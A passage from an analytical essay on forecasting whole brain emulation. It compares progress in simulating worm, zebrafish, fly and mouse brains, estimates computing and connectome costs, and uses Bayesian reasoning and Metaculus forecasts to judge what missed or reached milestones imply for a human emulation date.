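The run does show that the hardware exists. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. Feng and colleagues have since simulated a larger, though no more detailed, network on a Chinese supercomputer, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as in a human brain.

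| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain, part of a rat's cortex | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Rules about which cells' branches come close |
| Allen Institute, part of a mouse's visual cortex | 231,000 | – | Estimates from anatomy and recordings |
| Fugaku, a mouse's whole cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Strength of connections between regions |
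| Fudan University, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Brain scan of one of the researchers |
| Feng and colleagues, human scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Magnetic resonance imaging |

Feng and colleagues' program saves memory by recreating synapses with a fixed procedure whenever it needs them, instead of storing every one. That works because a rule generated the connections in the first place. Nobody knows a rule that would regenerate the wiring of an actual brain, so an emulation would have to store all of it. Researchers have already simulated more neurons than a mouse brain has, and as many as a human brain has, without having emulated a worm, so the number of simulated neurons is a poor measure of progress toward emulation.

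### What a mouse emulation would have to run on

A simple model of the whole mouse brain needs much less computing power than the Fugaku run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, for models with one to five compartments per neuron. For 70 million neurons, this comes to about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (100 trillion operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One high-end graphics chip can already calculate that fast, but the most memory any such chip has is 288 gigabytes, so it would take four to seven chips to hold the model. The chips would then spend much of their time exchanging spikes.

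In his 2026 essay, Schons gives a much higher figure of 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s and about 20 chips. He also estimates that a simple neuron needs one to ten million operations a second, which would come to 0.07 to 0.7 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, so the higher figure probably includes something else. The difference hardly matters to a forecast, since Fugaku can reach 442 petaFLOP/s and large AI companies own far more computing power.

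The level of detail matters much more. Feng and colleagues estimate that the Fugaku run sustained 7.31 petaFLOP/s. If that was the run that took 32 seconds for each simulated second, it used about 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second, at least 6,000 times as many as Zanichelli and colleagues' simple models. Emulating a whole mouse brain at that level of detail in real time would take about 1,800 petaFLOP/s of sustained, rather than peak, computing speed. This would be expensive, but a government or a large company could afford it.

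### What a mouse emulation would add

Researchers have completed none of the five steps in the mouse. They have imaged 0.2% of the brain for a connectome and corrected a small part of that. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or 1.4% of the brain's neurons, at two images a second. Wang and colleagues' network predicts activity outside the data they trained it on, but only for the visual cortex. None of this work has produced a model that drives a body or contains anything that an individual mouse learned.

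A working mouse emulation would be stronger evidence about human emulation than a working emulation of a worm, fly or zebrafish. Its builders could not rely mainly on recordings, so they would have to infer what most of the neurons do from their structure and molecules, as the builders of a human emulation would. They would also need a wiring map of a whole mammalian brain, at a price someone would pay.

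The mouse would also be a good animal for testing an emulation. By using light to switch on particular groups of mouse neurons, neuroscientists have found groups that trigger attacks on intruders, parental behaviour, drinking or sleep. Modellers could activate the same groups in an emulation not fitted to those experiments and check whether the simulated mouse behaved the same way. This would be a far broader test than the fly's feeding reflex.

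Such an emulation would be weaker evidence about copying a particular person. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals and so to be generic, without any individual's memories or personality. A generic mouse would fail Kaufman's test for the same reason the worm models do, even if it behaved perfectly like a mouse.

If an emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons succeeds first, Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. He thinks it could also easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute expects a fish or fly emulation in three to eight years but gives no date for the mouse. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years of its fly video, which would be by 2028. BRAIN CONNECTS hopes to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain by that year.

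## What carries over from a small brain to a larger one

None of the four animals has reached the last of the five steps, and their progress on the other four steps does not follow brain size.

| Step | Worm | Zebrafish larva | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full connectome | Complete, except for some gap junctions | Draft, with errors still to correct | Complete, except for gap junctions | 0.2% of the brain imaged, little of it corrected |
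| Recording of over 90% of neurons | About half | Half to nine tenths, too slowly to show spikes | Single cells in the upper part of the brain only | About 1.4% |
| Prediction beyond the fitted data | Some seconds of activity; crawling | Up to half a minute, often little better than averages | Feeding and grooming reflexes, confirmed by perturbation | Responses of visual cortex to new films |
| Body with a broad range of behaviour | One behaviour | One behaviour | A few behaviours, mostly run by trained controllers | None |
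| What one individual learned | None | None | None | None |

The worm, zebrafish and fly fit badly with Collins's description of small animals as stepping stones in a "reasonably straightforward progression" from simple brains to complex ones. The mouse does fit, since it has the largest brain and is the furthest behind. The fly has 460 times as many neurons as the worm, but the fly, not the worm, has a model of nearly its whole brain whose predictions held up when experimenters switched neurons on and off in living animals. The zebrafish larva leads in recording, and the mouse has the best model of how a sensory area responds to new images.

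Schons's explanation is that slicing a brain, photographing the slices and tracing the neurons works much the same way in every species, so wiring maps advance roughly in order of size, but recording depends on the peculiarities of each animal. The zebrafish larva is transparent, and its brain is only about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It also breathes through its skin until it is about 15 days old, so researchers can hold it in a gel without paralysing or anaesthetising it. The fly's brain is smaller still, but air tubes run through it and scatter light. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it is often hard to see more than a tenth of a millimetre into it through the fly's outer shell with a common type of microscope. A crawling worm's head moves nearly twice its own width every second.

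Several of the problems in emulating the worm were specific to it and did not delay work on the fly. Most of the worm's neurons do not spike, and nobody could tell from images which of its connections excite and which inhibit. For the fly, Shiu and colleagues could use a standard spiking neuron model and transmitters predicted from images. Lack of progress on the worm is therefore weak evidence about whether a fly model will work, and a good fly model does not make the worm easier to emulate.

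### How far wiring fixes activity

Researchers will probably map the wiring of a mouse or human brain long before they record the activity of most of its neurons, so it matters how much of that activity the wiring determines.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this in a tiny circuit modelled on the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells that drives the stomach muscles. Three kinds of neuron there fire bursts in a fixed order, again and again, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. The modellers represented each kind with one model neuron and joined them with seven synapses. They had five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths, and the other three any of six, from 0 (no connection) to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to override whatever the receiving cell was doing. The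 number of possible circuits is

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and they simulated all of them.

About 4 million circuits, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. Of these, 452,516 (2.2% of all the circuits) were also within the normal range of recordings from 99 lobsters on all 15 features compared, such as the length of each burst. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from absent to maximal, while the seventh nearly always had to be weak. Even when the modellers picked out three groups of circuits whose 15 features agreed to within 10%, most of the synapses in each group still ranged over the whole scale.

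This is encouraging for emulating a typical lobster. About one random circuit in 45 produces a typical rhythm, so nobody has to measure every synapse precisely. But it is a serious problem for copying a particular lobster, because a model can match that lobster's rhythm perfectly with the wrong synapses and might then behave differently when conditions change. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to work under several neuromodulators would rule out more candidates, and perturbation tests should do the same.

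The experiment shows which circuits could work, but not whether real lobsters use them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can settle how animals are built. Their objection bears on how much lobsters vary, but even if all lobsters shared one circuit, a modeller could not identify it from the rhythm alone.

The same difficulty appears in larger networks. In *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) point out that realistic models of spiking networks remain underconstrained even with the best available connectivity data. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 artificial networks on four tasks used in neuroscience. Harder tasks made the networks'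 activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike. If the same is true of brains, a demanding test of behaviour would be better evidence that a model's activity is right than that its synapses are.

Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system shows that wiring alone predicts some of the cells' responses well and others poorly. With the full wiring but random neuron properties, the model predicted well which cell types prefer bright stimuli and which prefer dark ones. It predicted poorly which cells respond to motion and in which direction. Training the neurons' properties on a motion task fixed this, but only with detailed wiring. Models given only the connections between cell types predicted activity poorly even after the same training.

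### Recording a few neurons to predict the rest

If wiring alone is not enough, a modeller can add recordings from some of the neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out when this should succeed. They used a "teacher" network to represent a real brain and a "student" network to represent the modeller's emulation. The student had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how sharply each responds to input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

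A simple version of such a network is

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(gⱼxⱼ + bⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the input that neuron i has built up, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from j to i, and φ is a curve that turns input into activity. The gain gⱼ and bias bⱼ belong to neuron j. If the wiring is known, only the gains and biases are missing, two numbers per neuron. A network the size of the fly's brain would then have about 280,000 unknowns, compared with more than 19 billion if the wiring were also unknown.

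The student predicted unrecorded neurons well above chance after seeing only a small number of recorded ones, while students without the wiring failed. The most important result for larger brains is that the number of neurons to record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent patterns needed to describe what the whole network does. A million neurons that always rose and fell together would have a dimensionality of one, so recording any one of them would be enough to know what the others were doing. The fly's compass circuit, one of the two fly circuits that supplied wiring for the teachers, has to represent a single angle, so it should need very few patterns.

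If a mouse's brain activity has low dimensionality, the million neurons researchers can already record might be more than enough. But a brain that perceives, remembers and plans more probably needs more patterns of activity, so dimensionality may grow with brain size. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar can also estimate which neurons are most useful to record, but in a mouse some of those might be too deep for a microscope to reach.

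Their result has a more basic limit, because the teachers were simulated. The student used the same kind of equation as the teacher and lacked only some of the parameter values. A model of a real brain may also have the wrong equations. Randi and colleagues saw something like this in the worm. Even with the best possible synapse strengths, their model predicted the measured responses poorly, partly because it left out signalling by neuropeptides.

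### Why a mammal has to be modelled from structure

Light microscopes can record from a much smaller share of a large brain than of a small one, because light reaches only a short way into living tissue. Two-photon microscopes, the usual tool for seeing deep into a brain, can record to a depth of about 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres in a mouse, which is more than the full thickness of a zebrafish larva's brain. If a mouse brain were a ball of 450 cubic millimetres and light could enter from every side, which is a very generous assumption, the outermost 0.8 millimetres would hold about 42% of its volume. In a ball the size of a human brain, the same layer would hold less than 4%. Electrodes reach deeper, but each one damages the tissue it passes through.

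Recording speed is a separate limit. Schons estimates that recording every mouse neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second. The largest mouse recording, which captured a million neurons at two images a second, made about 7,000 times fewer measurements a second. He says recording rates have risen about a thousandfold in 40 years, a doubling every four years. At that pace, closing the gap would take about 50 more years even if light could reach every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues do list recording 100 million neurons, more than a mouse has, as a challenge for the coming decade, but they warn that physical limits may cap the number.

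Mapping a brain's wiring has no such limit, so researchers will be able to map brains whose activity they cannot record. The gap between mapping and recording will be widest for humans.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose to bridge this gap with rules that predict a brain's function from its structure. Researchers would learn the rules by recording and perturbing a small animal's brain and then mapping that same brain. They would check the rules on another animal before applying them to a mammal whose brain they have scanned but mostly not recorded.

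Perturbation experiments are also feasible in small animals. Only about 0.01% of the possible pairs of fly neurons connect directly, so researchers who trusted the wiring diagram could test about two million pairs instead of 20 billion. A mouse has 70 million neurons with thousands of synapses each, and nobody could test those hundreds of billions of synapses one at a time.

Collins suggests the Etruscan shrew as an intermediate animal in this plan. Its cortex is 0.4 to 0.5 millimetres thick, so a two-photon microscope can image its full depth, but not the deeper parts of the brain. Modellers would have to infer how those parts behave from their structure, as they would in a mouse or a human, but the shrew's brain is smaller and they could check their model against a mammal's whole cortex.

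Modellers may also be able to learn some of the rules directly from the mouse, without the small animals. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex. The model combines wiring from electron microscopy with measurements of how each cell type fires, how its synapses behave and how it responds in a living animal. The team trained it only on brief recordings of responses to moving stripes, and it then handled new contrasts and natural scenes. Modellers could try rules learned in the visual cortex on regions that no microscope can reach. They would still need some recordings from those regions to check the rules, and no one yet knows how similar the regions are.

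### Whether the rules would transfer

Different species' neurons use related ion channels and many of the same transmitters, which suggests that rules learned in one brain might hold in another. Lappalainen and colleagues show that their method of predicting activity from wiring is more likely to work when neurons are sparsely connected, and they describe this sparseness as universal across species and brain regions. Shiu's fly model also uses surprisingly few rules. It treats every neuron as identical and has one adjustable number, yet it predicted which neurons matter for feeding. If larger brains can be simplified in the same way, there may be few rules to transfer.

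Attempts to move a model between animals of the same species have been less encouraging. The one number tuned in Shiu's model was set on the first fly, and it produced only a weak feeding response in Minnick and colleagues' second fly. The cause is probably a difference in the images rather than the flies, but anyone who applied the same rules to a mouse would have this problem on a larger scale. In the zebrafish, Zanichelli and colleagues report that a network that forecasts brain activity did no better after extra training on two other fish, though they caution that one failed attempt on a new benchmark means little. In the mouse, transfer worked, but Wang and colleagues still had to fit part of their network to recordings from each new animal, which cannot be made from a dead brain.

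A rule learned from one species can get even the direction of an effect wrong in another. Shiu and colleagues found that their fly model worked much better when it treated glutamate as always inhibitory. In fish and mammals, glutamate is the main excitatory transmitter, so applying the fly rule to a mouse model would turn most of the excitation in its cortex into inhibition. Nobody would make that mistake, since biologists have known about this difference for decades, but a similar difference in a less-studied receptor or ion channel could go unnoticed.

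Nobody had measured most of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm took their properties from related channels in other animals, a method Collins considers error-prone. Schons calls the wider idea of inferring activity from structure speculative and "surprisingly underexplored". He also warns that modellers might need hundreds of kinds of molecular label for each neuron, instead of a few.

The method for finding the rules will probably carry over better than the rules themselves. Researchers who have learned from a fly how many labels they need, and how to fit a model to wiring and activity from one animal, will not have to work that out again in a mouse. The numbers in the rules will probably have to come from closer relatives of humans, so the zebrafish is a better source than the fly, and the mouse is better than both. The fly would still be the best animal for testing whether the approach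 works at all, because its genetic tools let experimenters check predictions one cell type at a time.

### A date from two connectomes

It is tempting to get a date for a human connectome by drawing a line through the animals already finished. The worm's 302 neurons came in 1986 and the fly's 139,255 in 2024. That is a 461-fold increase, or 8.85 doublings, in 38 years, so the number of mapped neurons doubled every 4.3 years. A mouse has about 503 times as many neurons as a fly, which is 9.0 more doublings:

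2024 + 9.0 × 4.3 ≈ 2062

A human brain needs 19.2 doublings from the fly, which gives about 2106.

These dates are less precise than they look, because they depend on what is counted and where the trend line starts. Starting it in 2020, when researchers published a map of some 22,000 neurons in about half of a fly's central brain, gives a doubling time of 1.5 years. Counting the volume of tissue instead of neurons gives 8.8 years, because the fly's brain is only about 20 times the volume of the worm's body.

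| What is doubling | Doubling time | Mouse connectome | Human connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, worm (1986) to fly (2024) | 4.3 years | 2062 | 2106 |
| Neurons, half a fly brain (2020) to a whole one (2024) | 1.5 years | 2037 | 2053 |
| Volume, worm (1986) to fly (2024) | 8.8 years | 2142 | 2242 |

The three lines give dates for human brain emulation that span almost two centuries, and none is obviously the right one. Any two points lie on a straight line, so two points cannot show whether progress was steady.

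The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen unevenly. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 for recent zebrafish work, which averages to a halving every 5.2 years over 38 years. But tracing a fly neuron took 11.2 hours of human work in 2018 and probably between 4.5 and 9 hours in the half-brain map of 2020, based on that map's estimated 50 to 100 person-years of work. FlyWire reduced this to between 19 and 28 minutes, depending on the estimate. Most of the reduction came from better software within a few years. If Google's PATHFINDER does speed up proofreading 80-fold in mouse tissue, that one program would match about 33 years of decline at the average rate.

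The date also depends on the budget. At those prices, the worm's connectome cost about $5 million, and a fly-sized one costs about $14 million despite having many more neurons. Mapping a mouse brain for $14 million would require a price of 20 cents per neuron. With the billion dollars that Schons assumes, the price would only have to fall to about $10. The larger budget makes up for a 70-fold fall in price, which would take about 32 years on the average trend. Mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a price of a cent per neuron.

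Even a correct forecast of when a connectome will be finished would not show when an emulation will follow. The worm still has no emulation four decades after its connectome was published. The fly's connectome and Shiu's model came out in the same year, but the fly is also a long way from being emulated. The delay after a connectome therefore has no typical length, and depends on whether researchers have already learned to predict neural activity from structure. If they have, a mouse model could follow the mouse connectome quickly. Otherwise, they would have the same problem they had with the worm in 1986, but with 70 million neurons instead of 302.

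### What small animals barely test

Everything above concerns a generic brain, but a person who wanted to be emulated would want their own brain emulated. Work on small animals gives little practice at emulating a particular individual.

Memory is the clearest gap. Zanichelli and colleagues grade a model's capacity to learn by whether it lasts seconds, days or years. A worm does not live long enough to remember anything for years, and a zebrafish larva starts getting used to repeated stimuli only about a day before the age at which researchers recorded the fish in the same-animal dataset. Flies remember being rejected in courtship and how earlier fights ended, but they live only for months. Of the four animals, only the mouse could hold a memory for years.

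The mouse also offers the best test of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Suthard and colleagues, who used light to reactivate cells in a mouse's hippocampus that store a fear memory, and saw the same patterns of activity as when the memory returns naturally. Suppose researchers marked such cells in a living mouse, then scanned and emulated it. Activating those cells in the emulation should make it freeze, but the same activation should not make an emulation of an untrained mouse freeze. The patterns also involved astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that most brain models leave out.

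Individuality is hard to study in worms because they behave so much alike. Zanichelli and colleagues cite findings that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, even though mostly the same neurons touch in each worm. Nobody knows whether those differences affect behaviour. If they mostly do not, a model of a larger brain could ignore much of the individual wiring. Otherwise, worms have more individuality than researchers have seen in their behaviour so far.

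The successful emulations so far also don't show how accurately a person's brain would have to be copied. Shiu's model of the feeding circuit tolerated large changes in connection strength, while models of the fly's compass lost their heading after tiny ones. A brain needs both kinds of circuit, and personal memories may depend more on the sensitive kind.

The lobster result makes this problem worse for a copy of a particular person. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, and Prinz's circuits show that a network can behave normally with very different strengths. A modeller who adjusted an emulation until it acted like a healthy human would therefore have no reason to expect it to have the right memories. The modeller would have to infer the strengths from the scanned tissue, using the same structure-to-function rules, accurately enough to distinguish one person's synapses from another's.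 No experiment in the four animals has yet measured how accurate such inferences are.

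## How forecasters read milestones that are reached or missed

Forecasters have argued about the worm for longer than about any other milestone, and people who agree on the facts have drawn opposite conclusions. Kaufman surveyed the worm projects in 2011, expecting to find a working simulation. He found none, and wrote that human emulation looked "a very long way out, probably hundreds of years". *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, written by a worm modeller and published in Asterisk in 2025, reviews much the same record of failure but argues that worm brains can and will be simulated.

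### Kaufman's multiplication

Commenters asked how a missing worm could imply centuries, and Kaufman set out his arithmetic. It had been 25 years since the wiring map appeared, and he allowed another ten for solving the worm. He guessed that a worm takes about a hundredth of the discovery and innovation that a person would, and that early successes would attract enough people to make the work ten times faster:

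(100 / 10) × (25 + 10) = 350 years

Kaufman added that the error bars were very wide. With this formula, each year of delay in emulating the worm adds ten years to the human date. Rerunning it in 2021, when he thought the worm was nowhere near on track, would have given 450 years. The answer also depends heavily on his two guesses. If he had guessed that the worm took a tenth of the work instead of a hundredth, the formula would have given 35 years.

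One commenter cited the Human Genome Project, which had seemed hopelessly slow until better methods arrived, as if developing those methods had been 90% of the real work. Kaufman replied that he had been counting methods too, and that 99% of them would still need to be developed after a worm was simulated. He pointed out that worms are transparent, thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, and poor at learning, with few inputs and outputs and wiring that keeps its structure. He conceded that this was not strong evidence.

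Another commenter thought that most of the difficulty lay inside individual cells, in processes that affect firing and that nobody yet understood. That difficulty would be about the same for 302 neurons as for billions, so nobody could emulate a worm correctly until they were close to emulating larger brains too. If so, a late worm emulation does not imply a long wait for larger brains, and Kaufman's multiplication is the wrong calculation. The fly is also evidence against Kaufman's formula, which assumes that difficulty rises with the size of the animal, because Shiu's fly model predicted feeding reflexes before anyone had a good worm emulation.

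Someone else suggested that the record would be more worrying if a worm emulation had been working for a decade and nobody had made any headway on a snail, because that would suggest that the methods don't scale. In 2011, researchers might still have been missing just one breakthrough in method, after which progress on larger animals would be quick. This argument seems right, and it means that the most informative evidence about when a human brain could be emulated will come from the time between one successful emulation and the next, which nobody can measure yet.

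Kaufman's 2014 follow-up, *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, focused on what was missing, mainly the strengths of a living worm's connections, rather than on how long the work would take. This is a more useful way to revise a forecast, because other people can check later whether the obstacle is still there. Randi and colleagues' 2023 results suggest that knowing the connection strengths would not have been enough.

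### The 2021 review and the funding objection

The pessimistic follow-up by niconiconi, *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, ended by quoting Kaufman's verdict, but niconiconi later corrected it in three updates. The first added Kaufman's 2014 explanation and Dalrymple's remark about the $1 million that Nemaload never got. The next relayed a second-hand account of a talk on a failed worm simulation, apparently Dalrymple's. According to that account, the technology was now possible in theory, but nobody wanted it enough to develop it. The last referred readers to comments from people in the field, including Dalrymple's explanation of the lack of money and his list of recent progress.

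LessWrong's editors promoted the post to the front page, and people discussed it at meetups. A LessWrong reviewer later criticised it as inadequate at modelling the world. niconiconi replied that the post was meant to request information from the community, not to make a forecast, and that the original research for it had missed two relevant posts on the same site. The post kept its title, so anyone who cites it from memory is citing a version that its author considers incomplete.

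A commenter under niconiconi's review illustrated the funding objection with an analogy. An airliner first landed automatically in 1964, and the commenter thought similar guidance could have landed a rocket on its tail at around that time. SpaceX first landed a rocket this way after a payload launch in 2015. The commenter asked whether anyone should have moved the expected date to "centuries" if a poorly funded laboratory had promised in 1970 to land a rocket this way by 1980 and failed.

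They should not have, since tail landings succeeded 35 years later. But the commenter chose a technology that eventually worked. In 1980 the laboratory's failure would have looked the same if tail landings had been impossible. The laboratory would also have been badly wrong, because it promised in ten years something that took 45. The analogy is a good argument against Kaufman's estimate of centuries, but it doesn't support Dalrymple's dates.

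People can make the funding objection about any failed project, so it needs evidence beyond the failure itself. For the worm there is some, since OpenWorm and Nemaload had little money and few people worked on the problem. When Boyden and Körding presented their plan for the worm in 2025, they described it as a test bed for "a first actual attempt". They were describing their own approach and hoping for funding, but the phrase fits the record.

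However, a forecaster who accepts the objection should not simply move the human date earlier. Lack of interest delays an emulation just as difficulty does, and the delay lasts until someone funds the work. Funding would also take time to have an effect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a LessWrong memo by djbinder, estimates that a billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times what the world now spends each year on brain emulation. It argues that a field of a few hundred people could not absorb that much money quickly, because hiring, training and building laboratories take years.

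Dalrymple's expectations for humans never depended on the worm. In 2011 he told Kaufman's readers that he was confident human uploads would exist within his lifetime, although nobody could yet say which imaging technology would make them possible. By 2023 he was proposing a crash programme to upload people. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses the proposal, with Sandberg among the participants. He may be right that the worm is weak evidence about the human case, but then a success with the worm in 2014 would have been weak evidence too.

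### What a miss is worth

Much of this dispute depends on how likely a project would have been to miss its milestone even if the worm were easy to emulate. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning.

Call the worm "easy" if a well-resourced team could emulate it in about a decade, and start with a 50% chance that it is. Suppose that such a team would miss its date only 10% of the time if the worm is easy, and always if it is hard. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after a new observation, then yields

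P(easy | miss) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

Now suppose there was only a 20% chance that the attempt was well resourced, and that an under-resourced attempt always misses. The chance of a miss on an easy worm rises to

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82

and the same rule gives 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.5), or about 45%. The miss has hardly changed anything.

| Chance that the attempt was well resourced | Chance that the worm is easy, after a miss |
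|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 0% | 50% |

Two people could therefore agree about every neuron in the worm and still end up at 9% and 45%, because they disagree about budgets.

There were about five projects. If each had been an independent attempt with a 20% chance of being well resourced, five misses would lower the probability to 27%. But they were not independent, because they all lacked the same measurements and most lacked money. If whatever stopped one would have stopped them all, five misses are no stronger evidence than one, and the probability stays at 45%. The right figure is presumably between the two.

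The miss also lowers the probability that the attempt was well resourced, from 20% to 12% with these numbers, because an under-resourced attempt is more likely to miss. This inference is legitimate, but a person who makes it after every failure can keep believing indefinitely that the animal is easy to emulate. Forecasters should therefore take the budget from the project's accounts rather than infer it from the result.

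A forecaster might think there is a 20% chance of a human emulation by 2060 if the worm is easy to emulate and a 10% chance if it is hard. With a 50% chance that the worm is easy, the human forecast is 15%. The harsh reading of the miss lowers it to about 11%, and the lenient one to 14.5%. To conclude from a late worm emulation that a human one is "hundreds of years" away, the forecaster would have to believe, as Kaufman did in 2011, that the difficulty of emulating a human is much more closely linked to the difficulty of emulating a worm than these numbers assume. The differences between the four animals suggest that the link is not that close.

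### What a success is worth

The same rule works for successes. Imagine an announcement with loose criteria, such as a simulated worm that crawls convincingly. A team would manage it 90% of the time if the worm is easy, but also 60% of the time if it is hard, because trained controllers or generous judging can make up for a poor brain model. The success raises the probability of an easy worm from 50% to only 60%:

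P(easy | success) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

Missing such a loose target would be much more informative than hitting it and would lower the probability to 20%. With a strict test, passing is more informative than failing. Suppose a team would pass the test 50% of the time if the worm is easy to emulate and 2% of the time if it is hard.

| Test | Passes if easy | Passes if hard | Chance of easy after a pass | After a miss |
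|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 96% | 34% |

In both rows, the estimates after a pass and after a miss average to the starting 50% when weighted by the probability of each result. For the loose test, a 75% chance of ending at 60% and a 25% chance of ending at 20% average to 50%. A forecaster who would raise their estimate a lot after a pass must therefore either expect a pass to be unlikely or be ready to lower it a lot after a miss. The easiest way to keep the two revisions consistent is to write both down before the result is known.

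Eon's fly video was a loose success in this sense, since the controllers would have produced a walk with almost any brain attached.

### Live forecasts of the worm and the mouse

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts into a community forecast. Its most popular question on the subject is *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists?* (2020). The community forecast was 30% in October 2024, still 30% in September 2025, and 33% in October 2025, five months before Eon's announcement.

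In another Metaculus question, *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system reproduce…*, forecasters predict the year in which a model will show the worm's full behavioural repertoire with at least 90% accuracy. The median answer was 2063 in mid-October 2025, with ten forecasters, and 2050 in August 2026, with 14.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
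| Worm uploaded to top neuroscientists' satisfaction before 2030 | 33% | October 2025 | 115 |
| Worm model with full repertoire at 90% accuracy | 2050 | August 2026 | 14 |
| Worm model that predicts every neuron's response to stimulating one, before 2031, given funding | 25% | December 2023, when forecasting closed | 16 |
| Exascale connectome mapped and public by June 2031 | 58% | October 2025 | 27 |

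With 14 forecasters, the median on the repertoire question depends mostly on who takes part, so its 13-year shift is weak evidence that forecasters were responding to the fly models or Eon. The median had already moved from 2059 to 2063 within two weeks in October 2025, with the same number of forecasters and no obvious news. Four newcomers with early dates could have produced most of the later change without anyone else revising their forecast.

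The forecasts on the two worm questions are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 33% chance of a satisfactory upload before 2030. For the full repertoire, the median was 2063 and the range around it began at 2044. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as is usual on Metaculus, forecasters gave only a 25% chance of the full repertoire by 2044. So an upload that satisfies experts seemed more likely within about four years than a 90% model within about nineteen. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap. The rest probably comes from the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. A panel of neuroscientists might be satisfied by much less than every behaviour, or might be impossible to satisfy, and the question's title does not show which.

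Two other Metaculus questions bear on the funding objection. One, opened in September 2023, asked what would happen if a focused research organisation got the money by 2025 to measure the input-output functions of the worm's neurons. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that a model would then predict, before 2031, what every neuron does when one is stimulated. On a companion question, 15 forecasters gave an 80% chance that someone would build a tool to perturb the worm's neurons while recording all of them. If the model needs the tool, these forecasts imply that the model would have about a 31% chance (25 / 80) once the tool existed. Forecasters seem to have believed that money would solve the measurement problem, but doubted that the measurements would lead to a successful model by 2031.

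That is the most direct evidence about how forecasters judge Dalrymple's objection, but it is weak. It comes from about fifteen people, and the funding condition seems to have failed, since the worm still had no such organisation in September 2025. Metaculus still displayed 25% in June 2026, but that figure dates from 2023, so it does not reflect Eon, the new fly maps or any other later development.

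The exascale question is only about mapping. If "exascale" means an exabyte, reaching it would require imaging about a whole mouse brain. The largest BRAIN CONNECTS project plans to produce a fortieth of that much data, and the programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a full mouse map by 2033. The 58% probability shown on Metaculus therefore looks high, unless a new project starts soon or the judges accept raw images as a map. Few people have tried to forecast the steps towards a mouse connectome in more detail. A Metaculus question about mapping milestones in "a mouse (or larger) brain" had five forecasters in October 2025.

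In 2023 Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the average "impact score" that judges would give a predictive worm model in 2032. The question is due to resolve in January 2033. Few other forecasts address how much a milestone matters rather than when it will happen, although the judges' scores may reflect the model's value to biology more than its relevance to humans.

### Two routes to a human date

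People who have studied the field for longer are more optimistic about small animals than the Metaculus forecasters are. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive "within the decade", at a project cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect a human effort in "about a decade or more", costing upwards of $10 billion, and compare the coalition it would need with the Human Genome Project or CERN. Their summary is partly a pitch to funders, in which they also say that anyone entering the field can have an outsized effect.

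Schons expects a well-validated fly or fish emulation in three to eight years, which from 2026 means 2029 to 2034. The Metaculus median for the 302-neuron worm is about twenty years later. The two forecasts can be reconciled. Schons thinks the worm is harder to record than its size suggests and expects the zebrafish to come first, and "well-validated and accurate" may be an easier standard than 90% of a full repertoire. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they refer to different animals and different standards.

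For humans, Schons offers the late 2040s and a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and describes these as optimistic numbers. He says they could be out by 20 to 50 years, which stretches the range to about the end of the century. The estimate is a chain. It applies only if an animal with fewer than a million neurons succeeds first, and a convincing mouse would come in between. Someone who gave the small animal 60% by 2034, the mouse 50% by 2040 after that, and the human 40% by 2050 after the mouse would be left with 12% for the whole chain. (Those percentages are illustrative; Schons attaches none to his steps.)

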